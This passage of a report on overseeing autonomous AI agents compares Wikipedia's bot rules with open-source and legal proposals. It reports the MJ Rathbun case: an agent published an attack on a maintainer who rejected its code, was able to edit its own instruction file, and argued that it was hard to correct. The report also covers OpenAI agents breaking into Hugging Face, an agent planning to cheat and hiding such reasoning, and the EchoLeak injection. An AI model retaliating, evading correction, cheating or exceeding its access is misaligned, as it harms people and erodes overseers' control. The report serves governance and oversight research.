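Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to the agent's blog without reading his account or the full thread. This suggests that a public record is of limited use when people judge a dispute without reading it. People who join a dispute on Wikipedia usually arrive on the page where the argument took place, but many of those judging Shambaugh never saw the thread.

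The news site Ars Technica then published an article with false quotes attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated them. Shambaugh saw the correction as accountability working, since readers knew which organisation to blame and it had a reputation to protect, whereas nobody yet knew who ran MJ Rathbun.

### The operator comes forward

The operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously six days after the attack. According to Shambaugh, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, open pull requests and blog about its work. They said they mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, and when it told them about a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

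The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. They also published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also "Don't be an asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines were added.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that its operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. His evidence included GitHub records of activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. The records are good evidence that a program was at work, but Shambaugh acknowledges that a person could have sent it an instruction at any point. His percentages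 are a judgement based partly on the word of someone he could not identify.

Even if the operator's account is true, they had told the agent to stop consulting them about replies, which removed the best chance anyone had to prevent the attack. The agent argued in a GitHub comment that operators could do little to correct an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. But an operator can also switch an agent off, as Cyberbot II's operator did. MJ Rathbun's operator left it running for six days after the attack.

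Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive. He asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record, much as Wikipedia keeps the history of a page. He also called for rules that platforms would have to enforce. These would make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and hold operators liable.

### The same agent at SymPy

MJ Rathbun also sent a pull request to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Contributors recognised the account and raised it on the project's mailing list. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) describes what happened next.

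SymPy's members had been discussing AI-generated code on the list since October 2025 and had adopted a policy only weeks before the agent arrived. The policy was based on the assumption that a person would use the AI and answer for the result. Someone pointed out on the list that with an agent, "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". On 13 February, Jassem Manita proposed an amendment to cover agents. His proposal was closed on 9 March without being adopted, and the issue he had opened about the gap was still unresolved on 7 May.

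SymPy refused the agent's code anyway. Maintainers don't need a rule about agents to turn down a pull request, whereas a Wikipedia administrator who blocks an account is expected to cite a policy. This may be one reason SymPy could leave the question open while English Wikipedia adopted its stricter guideline on AI writing in March.

### What six organisations require

Manita later wrote the study with Aziz Amari, so he was assessing a policy he had tried to change. They compared SymPy and matplotlib with LLVM, which makes tools for turning source code into working programs, and with three foundations that support many projects. They scored each policy from 0 to 5 on disclosure, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and maintainers' workload, for a maximum of 30.

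| Organisation | Disclosing AI use | Understanding the code | Agents acting without approval of each contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Required, with a label | Contributors must review it and be able to answer questions | Prohibited | 20 |
| matplotlib | Required in some cases | Contributors must understand and explain it | Prohibited; maintainers may ban or report accounts | 18 |
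| OpenInfra | Required, with one of two labels | A person must be involved and understand it | No separate rule | 18 |
| SymPy | Required | Contributors must understand and defend it | No separate rule | 12 |
| Apache Software Foundation | Recommended | No rule | No separate rule | 10 |
| Linux Foundation | No rule | No rule | No separate rule | 7 |

All six allow some use of AI as a tool, and they differ mostly because the organisations had different worries. Apache and the Linux Foundation focus on copyright, because a model might reproduce code whose licence conflicts with the project's own. Reviewers at SymPy and matplotlib were spending time on submissions that nobody could explain, so those projects focus on whether contributors understand their code. A foundation's total across the six scores can therefore be low because it has left review to its projects, and the total alone doesn't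 show this.

Rules can become stricter as they spread. Apache suggested a "Generated-by" label in 2023. OpenInfra made the label compulsory in 2025 and added a second one, "Assisted-By", for code that a person wrote with AI help.

LLVM's rule on answering questions is among the most demanding. It requires contributors to read everything the model produced, take full responsibility for it, and be able to answer questions during review. Manita and Amari interpret the rule as requiring contributors to answer without going back to the AI, but the passage they quote doesn't include that condition.

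Only LLVM and matplotlib address agents that act without a person approving each contribution. The other four hold "the contributor" responsible, so a maintainer has nobody to contact if the contributor is a program whose operator is unknown. Manita and Amari conclude that matplotlib's policy was the only one enforced against MJ Rathbun, but SymPy also turned the agent away. Matplotlib received full marks for enforcement, yet its policy didn't protect Shambaugh. A clear prohibition lets a maintainer close a request without a long argument, but it does little about what an agent publishes elsewhere. The study found no policy or regulation that deals with an agent attacking someone for rejecting its work.

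### The burden on maintainers

The study's starkest figures come from curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Its developers had paid people to report security flaws through HackerOne. By the time they ended the arrangement on 1 February 2026, reports were arriving at about eight times the normal rate and none were proving genuine. Previously, at least 15% had been genuine.

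These were security reports, not pull requests, and curl is an extreme case. LLVM's policy mentions an increase in "nuisance contributions" during 2025 but gives no number, so the workload is hard to measure across projects. Manita and Amari found that three of the six policies acknowledge the workload, but none limits how many requests an account may open or requires a wait between them.

A single project would struggle to enforce such a limit, because an operator can register another account or move to another project. The study suggests that hosting platforms should verify which accounts belong to agents, label them, and add "autonomous agent" as a separate category for reports. GitHub is much better placed to do this than a volunteer who sees only one project's requests.

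GitHub's *The cost of saying yes has changed* puts more weight on the opportunity. GitHub says developers can now hand a small task to an agent and judge the result, where they once had to take a colleague off other work. It therefore thinks the effort of writing new code is now a much weaker reason to refuse a request, but accepts that "understanding, reviewing, and owning" the code takes no less work than before. This matters most for volunteer maintainers, who receive whatever strangers choose to send, whereas a company can decide how many agents its staff will supervise.

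### A file of rules for agents

Some researchers want contributors to do more of the checking before a maintainer reviews their work. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each project's repository include an "Agent Governance Manifest" that both people and agents can read.

Maintainers would use the file to say which parts of the project are risky, what evidence a change to each part needs, how contributors may use agents, and what a person must confirm. For instance, a project could accept a spelling correction in its documentation with little evidence, but ask for extra tests and a named person's confirmation before anyone changes how it handles passwords.

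The contributor's agent would then prepare a package of evidence for each pull request, and the contributor would confirm it. A report would list anything missing and show whether the request had passed each "review gate", a condition it must meet before maintainers spend time on a final decision. Maintainers could still reject code that passed every gate.

The proposal resembles a request to Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group, but it would apply to each change, so it could suit agents that choose their own tasks. A maintainer can check the evidence for one fix even if nobody could have approved the agent's work in advance.

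Gao and her co-authors examined 50 GitHub repositories, along with 23,237 pull requests. General contribution rules and instructions for coding agents were common, but no repository had a project-wide system of this kind. The researchers then tested the manifest in a controlled comparison with reviewers and a separate check of whether contributors could manage the preparation:

- Fifteen people reviewed contributions with and without the manifest's materials, producing 75 results in all. They identified the exact risk level in 37 of 38 cases with the materials (97%) and 15 of 37 without them (41%). They rated the support they had at 6.14 out of 7 with the materials and 3.27 without.
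- Another 15 people used agents to prepare 45 evidence packages, all with the manifest, so there was nothing to compare them with. All of the packages represented the main facts about risk and readiness correctly, and 41 passed a strict check of their format.

These results are promising for a first test, but the reviewers with the manifest had materials designed to make the risk level clear, so a large improvement on that measure is not very surprising. Identifying the risk level is also only a small part of deciding whether code is correct. The people preparing packages were trying to follow the rules, whereas MJ Rathbun's request broke a policy already in matplotlib's public contributing guide. A better-organised file would not help if the operator doesn't make the agent read it. Maintainers could still close a request that arrived without the evidence, which should take much less time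 than reading the code.

### The case for accepting agents' work

MJ Rathbun made the simplest argument for accepting agents' contributions, which is that maintainers should judge code on its merits. Users benefit from a bug fix no matter who wrote it, and many projects have more bugs than their volunteers can fix. Shambaugh himself sees "quite a lot of potential" for agents to improve software, though in February he thought they had not reached it yet. He told the agent that matplotlib's policies would adapt as AI became more reliable.

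Agents can also help with the shortage of reviewers. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Addy Osmani argues that review has become the bottleneck because an agent can produce a thousand lines of code in moments, while people read no faster than before. He adds that the same tools are his best way to keep up. A maintainer could have an agent run tests, look for duplicate requests and explain unfamiliar code. This would reduce the work of reviewing, but someone would still have to become confident that the change is right.

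Some contributors think that who wrote the code is a distraction. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a discussion on the forum of the software company Modular, one person argues that the main problem is the rate of change. They were writing about a programming language's standard library, the shared code that almost every program in the language relies on. They think new features should arrive slowly enough for people to use them and report problems before others build on them. A rule based on this argument would limit people and agents alike, so maintainers could apply it without working out whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

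The argument from merit is weakest for tasks that maintainers reserve for beginners. LLVM doesn't let people use AI for its "good first issues" either. A person who fixes one may stay for years and eventually review other people's work, and Shambaugh thought teaching was wasted on "ephemeral AI agents". That objection would be weaker if an agent kept a lasting record of reviewers' feedback and had an identified operator who stayed with the project. MJ Rathbun had files that served as its memory, but the maintainers didn't know who operated it for most of the dispute.

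## Which parts of this arrangement could oversee autonomous agents elsewhere?

Wikipedia's editors and open-source maintainers could both reject an agent's work, but they had trouble finding out who ran the agent. AI agents also send emails, buy things and run code in places that have no talk pages, approval group or volunteers. Wikipedia's methods could help there only if they work without the community that produced them.

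### The case for carrying it over

Geiger and Halfaker knew that people who want to regulate automated systems look to Wikipedia for lessons. They reasoned that if its decentralised approach had left many conflicts between bots unresolved, that would have been an argument against using a similar approach elsewhere. They found no such pattern and concluded that the record does not give sufficient reason to question this kind of governance "in other platforms or areas".

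This claim removes an objection to copying Wikipedia's arrangement, but it doesn't show that the arrangement would work elsewhere, because the two researchers studied one community whose bots mostly did simple, repetitive jobs.

In 2024, Tsvetkova and colleagues cited Wikipedia as evidence that regulating bots can leave diversity intact, and argued that this diversity had made the site more resilient. When the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG stopped working for a while, people using slower tools or editing by hand eventually caught up with the vandalism.

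Wikipedians can also oversee a bot without understanding its code, because they judge its edits and question its operator. This could be an advantage with AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists people's limited understanding of how agents reach decisions as one obstacle to overseeing them, and Wikipedia's approach partly avoids that obstacle.

Diversity may be harder to preserve. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, nearly all of which relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A fault in one model could therefore appear in many operators' agents at once, whereas Cyberbot II's bug affected only Cyberbot II.

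### A bot and its developer as one unit

Geiger and Halfaker argue that researchers should study a bot and its developer as a single unit. Besides writing the program, the developer proposes tasks, defends them, answers complaints, fixes bugs and negotiates with the operators of similar bots. Anyone who studied only the code would miss most of the ways the community controls the bot.

Tsvetkova and her co-authors cite research suggesting that editors also see bots as extensions of their owners. It found that people who dealt with policing bots mostly criticised the legitimacy of the norms behind the sanctions.

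If this is right, Wikipedia has succeeded with bots largely by holding people responsible for them. An AI agent can answer a complaint itself, but its answer may not bind anyone.

This can go wrong even if everyone knows who the operator is. The operator of an older bot could predict its edits fairly well, but OpenAI was apparently surprised by what its agents did on DseWiki. An operator in that position can take responsibility for what its agents did, but can't credibly promise that they won't surprise it again.

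There may also be several operators. *How to Count AIs* (2026) uses the term "thin identity" for the link between an AI's actions and the people behind it. It describes a hypothetical agent that starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and delegates work to agents of unknown origin. Investigators would have to trace each action through all of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations assign responsibility to particular roles in advance, so that responsibility doesn't depend on identifying one decisive actor after a failure. Wikipedia's bot policy similarly requires a named operator before a bot's first edit.

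### Three of Ostrom's principles

In 1990 Elinor Ostrom described eight design principles that communities tended to follow when they had managed a shared resource for a long time. With bots, the resource most at risk is probably the time of the volunteers who check them, and three of her principles apply directly to protecting it.

The first is graduated sanctions. As *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, penalties should fit the seriousness and context of an offence, and other users or accountable officials should impose them. Wikipedia fits this well. Editors can start with a message, and the community can then set conditions, withdraw approval or ban someone from automated editing. Administrators may block a faulty bot immediately, but they can lift the block as easily, and it need not imply that the operator did anything wrong. Yobot's 19 blocks in eight years suggest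 that small penalties can accumulate without solving the underlying problem.

Ostrom also found that lasting communities had local ways to resolve conflicts with little money or effort. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds that these should be rapid. An operator's talk page is free to use, and a message there has often led to a repair within days. Talk pages fit this description much less well when people disagree about what a bot should do, as they did over Mathbot's lists. A complaint that takes little effort to make can also take up a lot of time for everyone who has to read it, especially if an agent wrote it.

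Her third relevant principle is nested authority, with local groups working inside larger ones. Wikipedia has such levels, but bots fit them imperfectly because bots cross the boundaries between projects, and AI agents cross many more. MJ Rathbun sent code to separate projects and published an attack on its own blog, and no single body had authority over the projects and the blog. Most proposals for overseeing agents aim to provide some of what such a body would.

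### Visible activity

Anyone can open a Wikipedia bot's contributions page and see every edit it has made. Software could record an AI agent's work more completely, including what the agent read before it acted. But those records usually belong to the operator or the AI company, and the people who run each website can see only what the agent did there.

Staufer and colleagues examined what developers had said publicly about how their agents identify themselves:

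| Practice | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish a stable identifier and internet addresses that sites can check | 7 |
| Explicitly make their traffic resemble a person's browser | 6 |
| Sign their requests cryptographically | 1 |

The researchers relied on public information and correspondence with developers and didn't test the agents, so the agents may behave better or worse than reported. What they found is still a poor starting point for anyone trying to tell whether a visitor to their site is an agent.

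*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an agent, meaning one running copy with its own user, memory and tools. The ID would link to information such as the agent's permissions. A website could then block one misbehaving instance without blocking everyone who uses the same model.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent shows that part of this is already practical. It digitally signs each request, and the website checks the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. But a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether identity schemes for agents would be effective or practical at scale.

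The main objection to agent IDs is that they depend on wide adoption. They are useless on sites that don't recognise them, and an operator who wants to avoid oversight will leave them off. Wikipedia's bot accounts have the same weakness, since someone can run a program from an ordinary account. Bot accounts are still useful because most operators cooperate, which lets editors concentrate on the rest. Agent IDs could help in the same way, but they wouldn't help with the agents that worry people most.

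### Honest records

A bot's operator writes its edit summaries in advance, so they can be wrong, as Cyberbot II's were. An AI agent can write a new explanation for each action, which may be more informative but can be false even when it reads well.

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed its plan to cheat. But they warn that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Training that strongly penalises a model for reasoning about cheating can also lead it to hide the behaviour.

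They therefore want developers and the businesses that deploy agents to keep activity logs that don't depend on the agent's own account. A log would record everything that went into the model, including instructions, web pages and tool results, and everything that came out, along with times and software versions. Separate logs for the model and the code around it would help investigators work out which had failed. Public reports could omit private details, while investigators could request the full record.

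The researchers applied their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. They couldn't tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The example shows why an investigator would want the logs, but it doesn't test how well people could use them.

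Companies also have to decide how long to keep logs. When Ezell and his co-authors wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require at least six months for high-risk systems. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that six months could pass before anyone recognises an attack that builds up gradually. Wikipedia's experience supports their point, since people could still read the first edits in the conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot when somebody eventually noticed it.

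Wikipedia can keep full records of its bots' activity because they do public work on public pages. An agent's logs may contain someone's emails, purchases and medical questions. Keeping them longer helps investigators but makes a leak more damaging. Some business customers have agreements under which AI companies store nothing by default. Privacy is therefore a strong objection to copying Wikipedia's openness, but not to keeping limited logs under strict access rules.

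### Reversible actions

People can undo much of what agents do as easily as a wiki edit, since programmers and office workers also keep earlier versions of their files. But nobody can take back a sent email or confidential information that a stranger has read.

Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", which would void or undo an agent's actions. For example, a company could use them to reverse a mistaken change to its pay records. Unlike IDs, rollbacks would be useful to the first organisation that adopted them. But *Regulating AI Agents* cautions that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work when agents are in unfamiliar situations, and may be impossible to apply to irreversible actions.

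When nobody can undo an action, someone has to check it beforehand, as open-source maintainers do with code. Staufer and colleagues found four browser agents that asked for the user's approval at risky steps such as logins and payments. Such approval mainly protects the user, because a message the user approves may still harm someone else.

If prevention fails, people can still learn from the incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard template for incident reports, so that others can compare cases and look for common causes. People would have to supply many of these reports. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

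Legal duties to report AI incidents are narrower than the practice on Wikipedia, where an editor can report a bot that has done something odd without first proving that it caused serious harm. California's law requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and New York has adopted the same one. Aviation also collects reports of near misses, but Sidhu and her co-authors found no widely adopted system that does this for AI.

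Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts about what a report on an attack against an agent should contain. The experts' suggestions included the agent's memory, its tools and how much freedom it had. There was no security reporting standard for agents, and it was still unclear how to record incidents efficiently. Some experts worried that detailed reports could leak private data or that attackers might target the reporting system.

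### A reachable operator

An AI agent that uses a model on a company's servers should in one respect be easier to trace than an anonymous bot, because the company has an account for whoever is paying. But as *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains, the affected site can't see that account, and the company can't see what the agent does on the site. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, each company investigated separately, and nobody knew who was responsible until the two investigations connected.

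One solution is to register operators in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's proposal for a tiered register of agents modelled on corporate law. It would combine liability protection, a bond (money set aside against possible harm) and a dispute procedure. Insurers, courts and people dealing with an agent could consult the register. Like bot approval, this would identify someone before anything went wrong. It remains a proposal, and it would deal with an agent that strayed from its registered purpose only after the agent had done so. *AI Identity* (2026) reported in April that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

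Careless and malicious operators are the least likely to register. Chocron and colleagues suggest a way to trace their agents too:

1. Someone affected by an agent asks an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, for help.
2. That body places a distinctive code, such as an invented order number, where the agent will read it.
3. The agent passes the text to its language model, so the code ends up in the AI company's logs.
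4. The authorised body sends the company the code and a narrow period to search.
5. The company finds the matching account and can warn its owner or suspend it.

A malicious operator could filter out strange codes, so the researchers also built signals from features the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of subject and style. In tests with agents that browsed, communicated and carried out cyber tasks, simple codes worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and the subtler signals survived attempts to remove them.

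This is the best-tested answer to unreachable operators, but it depends on the AI company keeping logs and cooperating. It doesn't cover agents whose models run on the operator's own computers. A code on one DseWiki page might have led quickly to OpenAI, provided the moderator had found an authorised body to ask and OpenAI logged its test agents as it would log a customer's agents.

Privacy is another objection to registers and tracing, since people may have good reasons not to attach their names to everything their agents do. Chan and colleagues reply that the link between a person and an agent need not be public. A trusted body could hold it for use in legal cases, or reveal only that a real person is responsible. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) also argues that accountability does not require identification, and cites a national identity system for agents in China that splits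 the information about who is behind them among different parties.

Wikipedia's practice of accepting usernames is useful here because editors with a complaint need someone who will reply and can stop the program, and they rarely need that person's legal name. A working contact address may therefore help them more than most of what a register would contain.

### Reviewers who can keep up

Having enough people to check the agents' work may be the hardest condition to meet, and not only in volunteer communities. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) found a similar problem in government. Its interviews suggest that agents produce too many events for a separate oversight team, so the departments that use them must do much of the checking, with some central control. Wikipedia divides the work in roughly this way between ordinary editors and the Bot Approvals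 Group, which is a point in favour of its model. Unlike a volunteer community, though, a department can make checking part of someone's job.

AI could do some of the reviewing. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt considers using agents to monitor other agents, since the monitors could work at the same speed. He warns that the monitors would be prone to the same failures, and that people who trusted the monitors might rely on agents more heavily, which would make any failure worse.

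Another option is to slow the agents down. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for a shared knowledge base that agents write and review, drawing on both Ostrom and Wikipedia. An agent that breaks the rules would first get a warning, then a limit on how fast it can contribute, then a loss of privileges, and eventually a ban. Because an agent may not remember a warning, the software would enforce the limits. For more severe penalties, it would also notify the operator, who could pause the agent and fix it. An agent that merely malfunctions would be quarantined for a limited time instead of being penalized.

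Johnson would also cap how many disputes an agent can file in a given period, an idea taken from Wikipedia's rule against repeated reverts. This would help with the problem TomWikiAssist raised, since an agent that writes complaints in seconds could no longer file them that fast.

Johnson tested other parts of the design in a simulation with 100 agents. Of the entries the design accepted, 82.6% were good, compared with 79.1% under a simple majority vote. With more troublesome agents, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. But the simulation never used the sanctions or the dispute limits, so these results don't show whether the parts borrowed from Ostrom and Wikipedia work.

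An operator who can open new accounts can easily avoid rate limits, as the 3,700 names on DseWiki illustrate. Johnson proposes giving newcomers very little influence and examining their contributions more closely. That may be fine in a system of only agents, but on a site like Wikipedia it would also affect new human editors, who already tend to leave when others reject their work. Slowing agents also makes them less useful, since speed is one reason to use them.

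Slowing agents down doesn't necessarily make their work accurate. *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* (2026), a companion review of 160 papers, concludes that rules about conduct alone can't stop false information from accumulating. An agent can be polite, stay within its limits and still cite a source that doesn't exist. Someone has to check the facts, and a rate limit helps only if it leaves them time to do so.

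### Which agents a community could oversee

*Resourced Authority* (2026) tries to define the kind of agent that a community could sensibly govern. Such an agent serves an identifiable group of people who disagree about what it should do. Its actions matter but are reversible, it operates repeatedly, and people can verify the results. Consumer chatbots fit badly because they have no clear membership, and personal assistants fit badly because they answer to one person. The paper excludes weapons because safety has to take priority over what any group of participants wants.

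Wikipedia's bots match this description closely. An agent that maintains a library's catalogue or sorts bug reports for a software project might too. The people affected would know each other's work and could change the agent's task or stop it.

TomWikiAssist and MJ Rathbun fit this arrangement much less well. Each worked for one person but acted in a community that had never asked for it. Such a community can set conditions for entry and remove an agent that breaks them. But the community can't decide what the agent does next or where it goes, so it still needs help from the operator, the AI company or the law.
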